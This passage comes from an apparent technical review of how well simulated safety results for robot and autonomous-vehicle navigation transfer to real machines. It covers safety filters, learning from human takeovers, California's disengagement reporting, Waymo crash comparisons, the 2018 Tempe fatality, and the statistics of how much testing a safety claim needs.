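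The policy can't avoid anything that the simplification removes. Xu and colleagues measure distances in directions 10 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of 35 centimetres at a range of two metres, wide enough for a thin pole to go undetected. They blame the sparse measurements for the way the robot dithers in passages with less than 10 to 20 centimetres of clearance on each side. Their policy ran on a physical drone and a four-legged robot without further training and avoided pedestrians, but these were demonstrations without a collision count, and a safety filter could correct the policy's commands.

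Designers can also rebuild real places inside the simulator. A common technique, *Gaussian splatting*, represents a scene as many small coloured blobs, fitted to photographs so that a computer can draw the scene from new viewpoints. Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *EmbodiedSplat*, rebuilt places from phone videos and trained robots in them to find the spot shown in a photograph. On the physical robot, the success rate was 20 percentage points higher than for a policy trained only on a large collection of scanned buildings, and 40 points higher than for one trained on artificial scenes. *ReaDy-Go* (2026) adds moving people to such scenes, and *AETHER* (2026) adds traffic, pedestrians and riders that respond to the car.

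A simulator with realistic images can still have unrealistic motion. *EIDA* (2026) therefore fits the simulator to how a particular robot turns commands into movement. Greater realism may not be necessary, since *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that cruder simulators can produce policies that navigate better in the real world. This may be because a crude simulator has fewer details for a policy to overfit to.

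### A vehicle that kept learning after simulation

Training can also continue on the physical machine, with its real noise, delays and tyres. Wang and colleagues did this with their drone, but its takeover rate stayed above the level reached in simulation.

*Human-guided Reinforcement Learning with Sim-to-real Transfer for Autonomous Navigation* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called Multi-Hug RL. It first trained a small network in simulation, with a person taking over when necessary. The algorithm replayed the human's steps more often than others and changed the reward when the human intervened. The method then simplified camera images into a *denoised representation*, which made simulated and real images more alike, and the policy steered a ground vehicle indoors and outdoors among fixed and moving obstacles. When the policy faced a situation it had not trained for and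 would have collided, a person took over by remote control, and the policy learned from the correction during the drive.

Wu and colleagues report that their method reached its destinations more reliably and safely than existing methods. The videos of physical drives on their project website show that the policy can work on a real vehicle, but not how often it fails. The remote takeovers are a practical way to repair a failure that somebody has anticipated, but they don't help with a danger that first appears after the person has left.

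### A humanoid without a filter

*DODGER* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy on a physical robot without a filter to correct it. During training, a filter calculated how it would change each action, but the simulator always executed the policy's original action. Training penalized the policy for actions that needed correction, and breaking the barrier rule reduced the credit it got for later success. In Yang and colleagues' training, by contrast, the filter keeps the policy from experiencing the consequences of most of its mistakes.

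In simulation, Park and colleagues' policy met their standard for success after 114 million steps, while a comparable learner that executed filtered actions needed 277 million. Their policy reached its goal in 97.3% of runs with an average of 12.5 moving obstacles in range.

In the one physical run described, a humanoid robot walked among five moving pedestrians and reached its goal without a collision. However, the barrier value h, which for moving obstacles depends on relative speed as well as distance, fell below zero three times. Twice, the detector had misjudged the outline of one or two people who were almost standing still, which made them seem to move. The third time, the system estimated a pedestrian's speed at 0.895 m/s, above the 0.8 m/s limit used in training.

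The policy therefore coped with errors that would also have misled a filter, which gives some support for training it well. But a single run is very little evidence about the collision rate, because a robot that collided in half of all such runs would still have an even chance of completing one without a collision.

### The same filter in simulation and reality

The best paired collision data come from *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), whose goal was a safety filter that needs only an ordinary camera and the robot's speed. In a scene rebuilt in simulation, a teacher filter used exact positions from the simulator to correct the policy's actions, and a student network learned to make the same corrections from three recent camera images. The teacher ignored people who appeared in none of the three images, because the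 student could not have learned to react to them. It also kept a larger margin to allow for people changing speed.

Yoo and colleagues tested three navigation policies, with and without the student filter, in the same three places. One policy had learned by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, both in simulation, while the third, ViNT, had learned from recordings of many different robots. Each row below averages 900 simulated or 90 physical runs:

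| Condition | Hit a person | Hit a fixed object | Any collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, simulated | 21.6% | 25.4% | 47.0% |
| No filter, physical | 32.2% | 24.4% | 56.7% |
| Filter, simulated | 10.8% | 3.1% | 13.9% |
| Filter, physical | 11.1% | 10.0% | 21.1% |

The filter clearly transferred to the physical robot. It reduced collisions from 51 to 19 in 90 runs, even though it had trained entirely in simulation and the five people in the tests were new to it. However, the physical robot with the filter collided about one and a half times as often as the simulated one. Chance could explain either difference in the last column, but both are in the same direction.

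The kind of collision that the simulation underestimated also changed. Without the filter, the physical robot hit people, but not fixed objects, more often than the simulation predicted. With the filter, it hit people almost exactly as often as predicted, but fixed objects three times as often. A single correction factor taken from the unfiltered runs would not have accounted for this change.

Simulated results for individual places were even less reliable. In the simulated lobby, ViNT avoided collisions in 70% of runs, more than either of the other policies, partly because it ran out of time in 32% of runs. In the real lobby, it avoided them in only 3 of 10 runs, while the imitation policy did so in 7 of 10. Ten runs are too few to establish a rate, but anyone choosing a policy for that lobby by simulated collisions would have picked ViNT.

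The filter increased the share of runs that timed out from 4% to 12% in simulation and from 2% to 10% on the physical robot. Even with the filter, one collision in five runs is far too many for a robot working among people.

### Learning from recorded collisions

A slow indoor robot can sometimes learn from real collisions without a simulator, as Gandhi and colleagues' drone did. In *DevGRU*, Han, Kim and Kim (2026) first trained a policy on about 10,000 examples of a person driving a wheeled robot through university buildings. They then let the policy drive the robot in the same buildings while an operator recorded every collision. For each collision, they used a map to calculate a path that would have avoided the obstacle. They added about 10,000 of these corrected examples to the data and retrained the policy, a procedure similar to DAgger.

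The score used to compare the versions is 0 for a failed run and otherwise the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path driven. The original policy averaged 0.25 and the retrained one 0.49. When the robot also corrected its estimate of where its next intermediate goal was, the score rose to 0.73. Adding the collision data helped, but it also doubled the training set, and another 10,000 ordinary examples might have helped too. Without goal correction, the retrained policy covered less of its routes on average, 73% compared with 82%.

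The complete system then drove two rounds on each of nine unfamiliar routes, 12 to 65 metres long, with an average score of 0.80. Judging by the route scores, it failed in 3 of 18 runs. These results come from a physical robot, so there is no transfer gap to estimate, but the method needs a robot that can hit walls thousands of times without hurting anyone.

### Do simulators rank policies correctly?

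Engineers often use a simulator only to choose between policies, so it must rank them correctly but need not predict their collision rates accurately. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, even the ranking was unreliable. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, largely because simulated robots slid along walls. Changing the simulator's settings made it much more predictive. For the scenes that Chhablani and colleagues rebuilt from phone videos, the correlation was 0.87 to 0.97.

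Studies of robot arms also disagree about how well simulated rankings match real ones. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.98 between the two for picking up objects, using 752 real trials. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models and found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58, with the largest losses in performance on tasks that need precise alignment or complicated contact. Avoiding a wall involves no such contact, so navigation policies may be easier to rank in simulation than policies for fitting a tube into a hole. But navigation among people has its own difficulties, and none of these studies tested it. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers need to check a simulator against paired real results, because realistic images alone don't prove that it is useful.

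These correlations concern task success, but Yoo and colleagues' results also provide a small test of whether simulation predicts collision rankings. Without the filter, the imitation policy collided in 38% of simulated runs and 47% of physical ones, the reinforcement learning policy in 50% and 60%, and ViNT in 52% and 63%. The order is the same in both settings, although the reinforcement learning policy and ViNT were only one collision apart in 30 physical runs each.

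A simulator can rank policies correctly and still be seriously wrong about how often they collide. Suppose three policies collide in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated runs and in 10%, 20% and 30% of real ones. The correlation between simulated and real collision rates is 1, and the simulator would identify the safest policy, but its collision rates would be ten times too low.

### When the estimate has to transfer

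A policy transfers if it still works on the physical machine. It is a much stronger claim to say that a safety estimate transfers, because the machine's real collision rate must then be close to the simulated one. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a safety estimate can fail to transfer. The simulator can create *false confidence* if it is too easy and real-world failures never appear in the test, or *false alarms* if it produces failures that don't happen in reality.

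Simulators can overstate or understate how well a policy will perform on a real machine. Yoo and colleagues' simulator was too optimistic. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), an automated driving system completed a real route in all three attempts but failed every time in a standard simulator, after about a fifth of the route. It completed all three simulated runs when the simulator used images rebuilt from the real scene. *GASE* (2026) reports that navigation succeeded less often in simulation than in reality because its simulator treated collisions more strictly. For robot arms, *DREAM* (2026) ranked three policies correctly but mostly put their success rates 7 to 14 percentage points too low. Developers therefore can't assume that a policy will always do worse in reality than in simulation by a fixed amount.

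Few studies measure the gap between simulation and reality in terms of safety. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of this gap in automated driving tests. Of these, 132 made a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality, but only 34 reported any safety outcome and only 26 reported a collision or crash rate. Most looked at whether sensor data or driving behaviour matched. A simulator can reproduce a car's average speed very accurately and still be wrong about the rare moments when the car fails to brake.

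Low collision rates are also hard to confirm on a physical machine. In *CeDR-Nav* (2026), simulated robots collided in 0 to 1% of runs, with 300 runs for each combination of robot size and environment. *ReaDy-Go* used ten physical runs for each task and place. A robot with a 10% collision rate would complete ten runs without a collision 35% of the time, so ten runs could easily fail to show that the physical rate was ten times a simulated rate of 1%.

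Collisions are even harder to measure when an operator intervenes to protect the robot. *CostNav* (2025) tested a policy trained in simulation on a 50 kg delivery robot in eight situations on a city pavement. The robot made contact in three. In one, it hit a plant and lost about 1 m/s of speed. In another, the operator stopped the robot, so the researchers used the speed lost in the plant collision to estimate how hard the impact would have been.

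Simulation can still make a few real tests more informative. *Sim2Val* (2025) does this by replaying real drives in a simulator. Suppose a robot passes people at an average distance of 80 centimetres in 50 real runs. Simulated copies of those runs average 90 centimetres, while 5,000 other simulated runs average 85. The 50 real runs were apparently easier than usual, by about 5 centimetres, so a better estimate of the real average is 75 centimetres. The simulator's 10-centimetre error cancels out because the correction uses only the difference between the two simulated averages.

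This works if simulated and real results rise and fall together. They did in *Sim2Val*'s road tests, which measured how well the car kept to the centre of its lane and how far it was from other road users. Collisions are harder to assess because if none of the 50 real runs ends in one, the real result is the same in every pair, and the runs can't show whether simulated collisions predict real ones.

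## Takeover and crash records from vehicles on public roads

Autonomous cars on public roads cover millions of miles and have enough collisions for researchers to calculate a rate, whereas fifty test runs in a corridor may not include any. Companies also record when a person takes control from the car. Both kinds of record reflect the whole service, including the choice of roads and the staff who help the cars, so researchers can seldom tell from them how much a training method contributed.

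### Counting disengagements in California

A *disengagement* happens when a vehicle's automated driving switches off and a person takes control. From 2014, California required companies that tested automated vehicles to report their disengagements every year. The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered takeovers that followed a failure of the technology or that "safe operation" required. Companies had to describe the circumstances of each disengagement in plain language and state whether the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it. They also had to report how many miles each car drove each month.

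California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. Companies no longer have to report disengagements, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The annual reports released in February 2026 are therefore probably the last. They cover more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

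Journalists often used these reports to rank companies, although California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) points out that the reports were not designed for this. One problem is that each company judged for itself whether safe operation required a takeover. Even the regulator seems to have been unsure what the rule covered. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new regulations describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule's wording was narrower.

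Suppose two companies' cars would each collide once every 10,000 miles without a driver. The first company tests downtown and tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, which they do every 1,000 miles. The second tests on quiet roads, tells its drivers to wait longer before taking over, and reports a takeover every 9,000 miles. The second company's cars would look nine times as safe by takeover rate, although both companies' cars are equally dangerous.

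The amount of testing also varied widely. According to Consumer Watchdog, the reports for 2016 showed that Tesla drove 530 miles, all in a single month, while Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, drove 635,868 miles. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested comparing each company with its own earlier results rather than with other companies. On that basis, Waymo's disengagement rate had fallen by 75%. This comparison is better, but it can still mislead if a company moves to easier roads or changes its instructions to drivers.

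The reports also excluded simulation, private roads, driving outside California, and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs in order to charge passengers. They therefore contained the least information about the cars furthest along in deployment. According to the State Assembly's paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers.

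### What companies report instead

The new regulations require companies to report crashes, miles driven, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. The DMV says disengagement reports gave it little meaningful information about safety. Companies had also opposed expanding disengagement reporting.

A braking event is reportable if the car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. These reports could reveal abrupt stops that collision counts miss, such as the ones that made HACO's simulated car hard to follow. But the reporting requirement applies only during testing and excludes roads with lower speed limits, where cars encounter most pedestrians.

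Under the rules, an *immobilisation* occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, either in person or remotely. It is the on-road equivalent of the filtered robot that stands in front of a crate forever. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco and Waymo cars stopped in the road. They eventually completed their trips, so it's unclear how many of the stops would count under the new definition.

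System failures are the closest replacement for disengagements. A company must report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the automated system from driving reliably. If the sensors and computers work normally but the policy steers towards a cyclist, the company might not have to report the takeover. Such cases are the most interesting for research on learning from takeovers, and the public record may now contain less about them than before.

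### Who can still take control

The most direct form of human backup is a *safety driver*, whom California calls a test driver. This person sits behind the wheel, monitors the road, the vehicle and the automated system, and must be ready to take over immediately. California's new rules require a company to drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can test a car without one, or 500,000 miles for a heavy lorry, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

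Trained safety drivers can respond quickly when the car warns them. An early Google report, which Automotive Fleet summarised, gave an average response time of 0.84 seconds after visual and audible alerts. At 30 mph, a car travels about 11 metres in that time. The figure doesn't apply when the car doesn't detect its own mistake, because then it gives no alert.

Some services instead carry a monitor who does not sit behind the wheel. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee in the passenger seat could command the car to stop but not steer it. Such a monitor can label a situation as dangerous, which is enough for methods like RLIF or EIL, but cannot demonstrate a swerve for HG-DAgger to copy.

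Remote staff work as either drivers or assistants. A *remote driver* can do some or all of the driving and needs a permit, a suitable licence and a clean enough driving record. A *remote assistant* gives guidance while the car keeps driving itself. The DMV dropped its plan to require an individual permit for remote assistants, partly because they do not drive. Its January draft of the rules did require that remote assistants be able to stop the car in its path (California DMV, 2026).

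Remote assistance can help a car stopped at a confusing roadblock, but it offers little protection against an imminent collision because the remote assistant must first understand the scene. Companies must answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds, but a car at 30 mph covers 400 metres in that time.

A person on board may also be too slow to take over. In October 2021, a rounding error shut down the automated system of a Pony.ai test car, and the car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds. The average takeover in the literature that Liang and colleagues reviewed took longer than that.

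### Tempe, March 2018

The best-documented failure of a safety driver happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*:

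| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | The laser scanner detects her, and the software classifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | The software sees an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around it |
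| 1.2 s | The software sees a bicycle fully in the car's path and recognises an emergency, but waits |
| 0.2 s | The wait ends, an alarm sounds and the car starts to slow down |
| 0.02 s | The safety driver turns the wheel |
| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop. Its radar first picked her up when the car was about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 mph. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 57 metres to stop from that speed. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

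Uber had added the one-second wait to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms. Braking at 7 m/s² during that second would have taken about 16 mph off the car's speed. If the software could no longer avoid the collision after the wait, it sounded the alarm and braked gently instead of at full strength, leaving the driver to handle the emergency. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking system.

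The driver had been looking down towards a phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew in its test cars from two people to one.

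Laboratory studies suggest that people pay less attention when they have little to do. Uber's software left out the emergency response on the assumption that the supervisor would provide it, so the design depended on the supervisor's attention in an emergency.

The takeover would also have been almost useless for training. A policy that copied the driver would have learned from steering that began 0.02 seconds before the impact. EIL labels the last 1.5 seconds before a takeover as mistaken, so it would have missed most of the software's mistake.

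### Training on recorded takeovers

Two studies from 2026 used recorded takeovers to improve driving models. One used takeovers from a simulator and the other from real roads, but both tested the improved models only in simulation.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called TakeVLA. It starts with a model that takes a camera image, writes a short driving instruction, such as "Decelerate to stay behind the car", and plans a matching path. The model drives in the CARLA simulator while a rule-based program with perfect knowledge of the simulated world monitors it. The program takes over for 2.5 seconds if a collision is less than a second away, if the model fails to slow down behind another car, or if it gets stuck in heavy traffic.

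To handle late takeovers, Gao and colleagues train the model to write a warning such as "Stop now to avoid a collision" during the second before the takeover, without telling it what action to take. The expert was not yet driving in that second, so the right steering isn't known exactly, but the model should clearly have responded to the danger. Because the model has learned to match its driving to its sentences, the warning should make it drive more cautiously.

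A second stage uses reinforcement learning. The method rebuilds each takeover scene as a two-second simulation with ten steps, has the model propose eight responses, and scores each step by

r = −(distance from the expert's path) − 30 if the car hits another road user

Responses that score above the average of the eight become more likely. Other road users follow their recorded paths, so they don't react to the car.

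Each of three rounds added about 50,000 samples, 40,000 from takeovers and 10,000 from the moments before them. Over the three rounds, the share of test routes that the car completed on time and without a violation rose from 64.8% to 73.7%. The average time to collision with vehicles and people ahead rose from 7.2 to 8.1 seconds. This suggests more cautious driving, but an average is of little use for judging the few moments when a crash is close.

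Most of the gain in success seems to come from having any takeover data. In the first round, copying the expert's takeovers raised success to 68.5%. Adding the warnings and reinforcement learning brought it to 68.8%, a difference of less than one route in the 220-route test. These additions mainly increased the distance the car kept. Without the penalty for collisions, the success rate was the same, but the average time to collision fell from 8.2 to 7.5 seconds.

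Training worked best when takeovers made up 20% of the samples and ordinary driving made up the other 80%. Training on takeovers alone gave the worst results, probably because a model trained only on emergencies loses the ability to drive normally. Mandlekar and colleagues had the same concern when they kept the machine's own steps in IWR.

*Improving While Deployed* used data from real takeovers in production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. A driver or safety tester supervised the automated system, and whenever this person took over, the vehicle saved the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after. After removing faulty recordings, the researchers had 11,162 segments, or about 186 hours of driving if each lasted the full minute.

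These logs support the earlier warning about using takeover rates to measure safety. Navigation problems, such as missing a right turn, accounted for 35.8% of the raw takeovers, lane changes for 33.5%, and obstacle avoidance for only 22.3%. A company could therefore cut its takeovers by a third just by fixing its navigation, with little effect on collisions.

The method described earlier creates versions of each human correction that start sooner. It then trains a second network to score these versions along with the driving model's own plans, and replaces the recorded path only if another scores clearly higher. It replaced about a third of the paths from the six seconds before a takeover.

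The researchers tested the result in 587 scenes rebuilt from takeover recordings that they had kept out of the training data:

| Training | All scenes | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.9% | 40.8% |
| Copying the recorded takeovers | 75.3% | 38.8% |
| *Improving While Deployed* | 81.6% | 51.0% |

Failures fell from 171 to 108, and plain copying achieved less than half of this reduction. When the method could move corrections at most 1.5 seconds earlier instead of 2.5, success fell from about 81% to 76%. This supports the idea that drivers' responses come too late to be good examples, although having more versions to choose from may also have helped.

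The result is promising because the mistakes, drivers and sensor noise in the training data were real. But the surrounding traffic in the test scenes replayed its recorded movements, so an oncoming driver would never slow down to let the car through or speed up to close a gap. All the scenes came from situations where somebody had taken over. The success rates therefore don't estimate how often the model would fail in ordinary driving. The study also did not test the retrained model on a road.

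### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has the largest record of cars operating without a human driver. Its cars had driven 271 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 841 (82%) fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

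The actual numbers of crashes follow from these figures, apart from rounding:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,026 | about 185 |
| Any airbag deployment | about 435 | about 78 |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |

The difference in injury crashes is too large to be due to chance. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is less certain because it is based on about three events. If the figure for human drivers is right, the true reduction could plausibly be from 85% to 99%.

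Waymo made this comparison itself, so the human benchmark deserves a close look. The company estimates it from police crash records and the number of miles people drive in the areas where it operates. It also raises the human injury rate to account for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which is reasonable but makes Waymo's advantage larger. Airbag deployments are a useful check because they depend less on whether someone reports a minor injury, and Waymo reports a reduction there too, of 82%.

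The benchmark represents average drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Doing better than them benefits the public if robotaxis replace their trips, but it doesn't show that a Waymo car drives better than a careful, sober person. In an earlier version of the comparison, with data to December 2025, Waymo described the human rates as rates for surface streets, which exclude freeways, so the results may be of little use for judging freeway driving.

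Waymo also has a paper, accepted by a journal, that covers its first 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. Waymo reports that injury crashes at intersections were 96% lower than the human benchmark, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% lower. It makes sense that the reduction is greatest where the car's decisions matter most, because even a careful driver can be hit from behind at a red light.

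An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found similar results. It examined 736 crashes on public roads in which automated driving was active. Many were trivial, so the researchers first identified the ones a human driver would probably have had to report to the police, which made up 22% of the total according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Of these reportable crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles for these cars, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

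The 68% and 82% figures are compatible because IIHS included crashes that only damaged property, while Waymo's headline figure covers injuries. Both figures favor Waymo, which is fairly strong evidence that its service has fewer crashes per mile than human drivers on the roads it uses.

There is no comparable evidence for cars with a safety driver on board. In the IIHS study, 25 of Waymo's 89 reportable crashes happened under supervision, but calculating a crash rate would require the matching mileage. The same is true of the study's 70 reportable crashes at other companies, 50 of them at Cruise. A comparison would also have to account for companies' tendency to put safety drivers in the cars and places they trust least. California's new requirement to report miles for both testing and deployment should at least provide the missing mileage.

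### Barred from the freeway

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. The DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways starting 11 November. According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), the DMV cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures.

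The ban covers commercial service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026) and will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. The ban was the second time that year that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

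Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction closure, so the incident adds nothing to its crash count. But a car that enters a closed lane may meet workers on foot who don't expect traffic there. The crash rate over 271 million miles can be low even if cars repeatedly fail at freeway construction closures, because those closures make up a tiny part of the miles driven.

Cars with the same software are also likely to make the same mistake, as three of them did here, whereas if one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly. But once the company finds a fix, it can install it in every car.

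The April regulations made the partial ban possible. Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's whole permit. Now it can also restrict particular roads, hours, weather conditions or fleet sizes, or require a person on board. This makes it easier for a regulator to act on a near miss without waiting for a serious crash like the one in October 2023, when another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

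### How these cars learned to drive

Waymo's safety record depends on sensors, maps, remote assistance and where the company chooses to operate, as well as on how its cars' policies learned, so it is not a test of learning from takeovers. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), which describes the company's general approach, argues that a car needs several kinds of sensor, not just cameras.

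In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving, combining imitation with reinforcement learning in simulation. In the hardest simulated scenes, the combination reduced failures by more than 38% compared with imitation alone. The human data came from ordinary driving rather than takeovers, and the study doesn't show what runs in Waymo's cars today.

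Public reporting rules do little to fill this gap. In California's disengagement reports, companies had to state who had ended automated driving and under what conditions, but not how the software had learned or whether they later used the takeover for training. Under the new rules, companies must describe their *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for its intended use. They must cover the safety of the artificial intelligence in this description, but they don't have to submit all the supporting evidence.

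A company could measure the effect of takeover data by retraining one version of its software with the data and another without, then comparing the two on the same streets with equally attentive safety drivers. *Improving While Deployed* made this comparison in reconstructed scenes, where a failure could not hurt anyone.

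## How much testing a claim of safety needs

A claim that a machine is safe covers all its future journeys but rests on a limited number of tests. A test record with no failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below some limit. A company would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles without a death to show that its vehicles' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Testers use simulation to reduce the distance they must drive, and regulators ask for several kinds of evidence together.

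### What a clean record proves

Suppose the corridor robot collides in a share p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of n runs without a collision is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 30%, ten clean runs in a row have a chance of 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so anyone who has seen ten clean runs can reasonably rule out a rate that high. By convention, statisticians rule out every rate that would produce such a good record less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the upper limit with 95% confidence:

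p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Highest collision rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For more than about 20 runs, the limit is close to 3/n. The true rate may be far below it, but the tests can't show that.

The delivery robot trained with PVP4Real stopped for a suddenly appearing person in all 20 trials, but at 95% confidence its failure rate could still be as high as 14%. With stationary obstacles, it failed 3 of 20 trials, so the rate could be as high as 34%. Kelly and colleagues' car had no collisions in five layouts, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. The humanoid succeeded in its only walk among five pedestrians, so its failure rate could be as high as 95%.

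These limits hold only if the researchers chose the policy before testing it. Suppose they test five versions, each of which fails 14% of the time, and report the best. Each version has a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 22%.

### Repeated runs in the same scenes

In simulation, Wang and colleagues' drone made about 50 flights without a collision. If the flights were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on its collision rate would be 5.8%, but the drone flew through the same ten scenes in each of five rounds.

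Suppose a policy always crashes in one kind of scene, which makes up a tenth of all scenes, and never crashes anywhere else. Ten randomly chosen scenes have a 35% chance of including none of that kind. Flying through each of the ten five times leaves that chance at 35%, whereas flying through fifty different scenes once each would reduce it to 0.5%. For this kind of failure, the drone's record counts as ten trials, so the limit is 26%.

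Repetition does help with failures that vary from run to run, such as those due to sensor noise. Most policies probably have both kinds. A common approximation for such cases is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs in each scene and ρ measures how similar the results within a scene are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With 50 flights, m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, there are about 17 effective trials and the limit is about 16%.

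### Hundreds of millions of miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied similar reasoning to cars for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Their benchmark was the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, they used a binomial calculation, which treats the distance as a long series of trials. If each mile is one trial, the number of miles without a death that would show a rate no worse than this is

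n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

Smaller mileage totals provide very little evidence about death rates. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety. A car ten times as deadly as a human driver would still have a 34% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

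Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes even more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure for showing a 20% improvement as 5 billion miles. It objects that RAND and two companies, Mobileye and Volvo, used a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes another method for zero to ten fatal crashes. This objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from a binomial calculation. It also matters little for the 5 billion, because a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have about 44 deaths over that distance, enough for the Gaussian to be fairly accurate.

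Kalra and Paddock concluded in their RAND study that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go into public use. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a driver, close to the distance calculated in that study, but they drove most of those miles after the service had opened.

### Testing the rare scenes more often

Most of those miles would be uneventful, whether on the road or in an ordinary simulator. Testers therefore make dangerous scenes more common in the simulator than they are in reality, then correct the result for the difference. This technique is called *importance sampling*.

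Suppose a person steps out from behind a parked van on one delivery in 10,000. The robot hits the person in 5% of these cases and never hits anyone otherwise, so its true rate is 5 collisions per million deliveries. An ordinary simulation of 100,000 deliveries would include about ten such encounters and have a 61% chance of showing no collisions.

Now let the person step out in half of 2,000 simulated deliveries. About 50 of the 1,000 encounters end in a collision. The simulator made the encounters 5,000 times as common as they really are, so each collision counts as only 1/5,000:

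50 × (0.0001/0.5) / 2,000 = 0.000005

This is the correct rate, with a standard error of about 14%. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million deliveries to produce as many collisions. The general formula is

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

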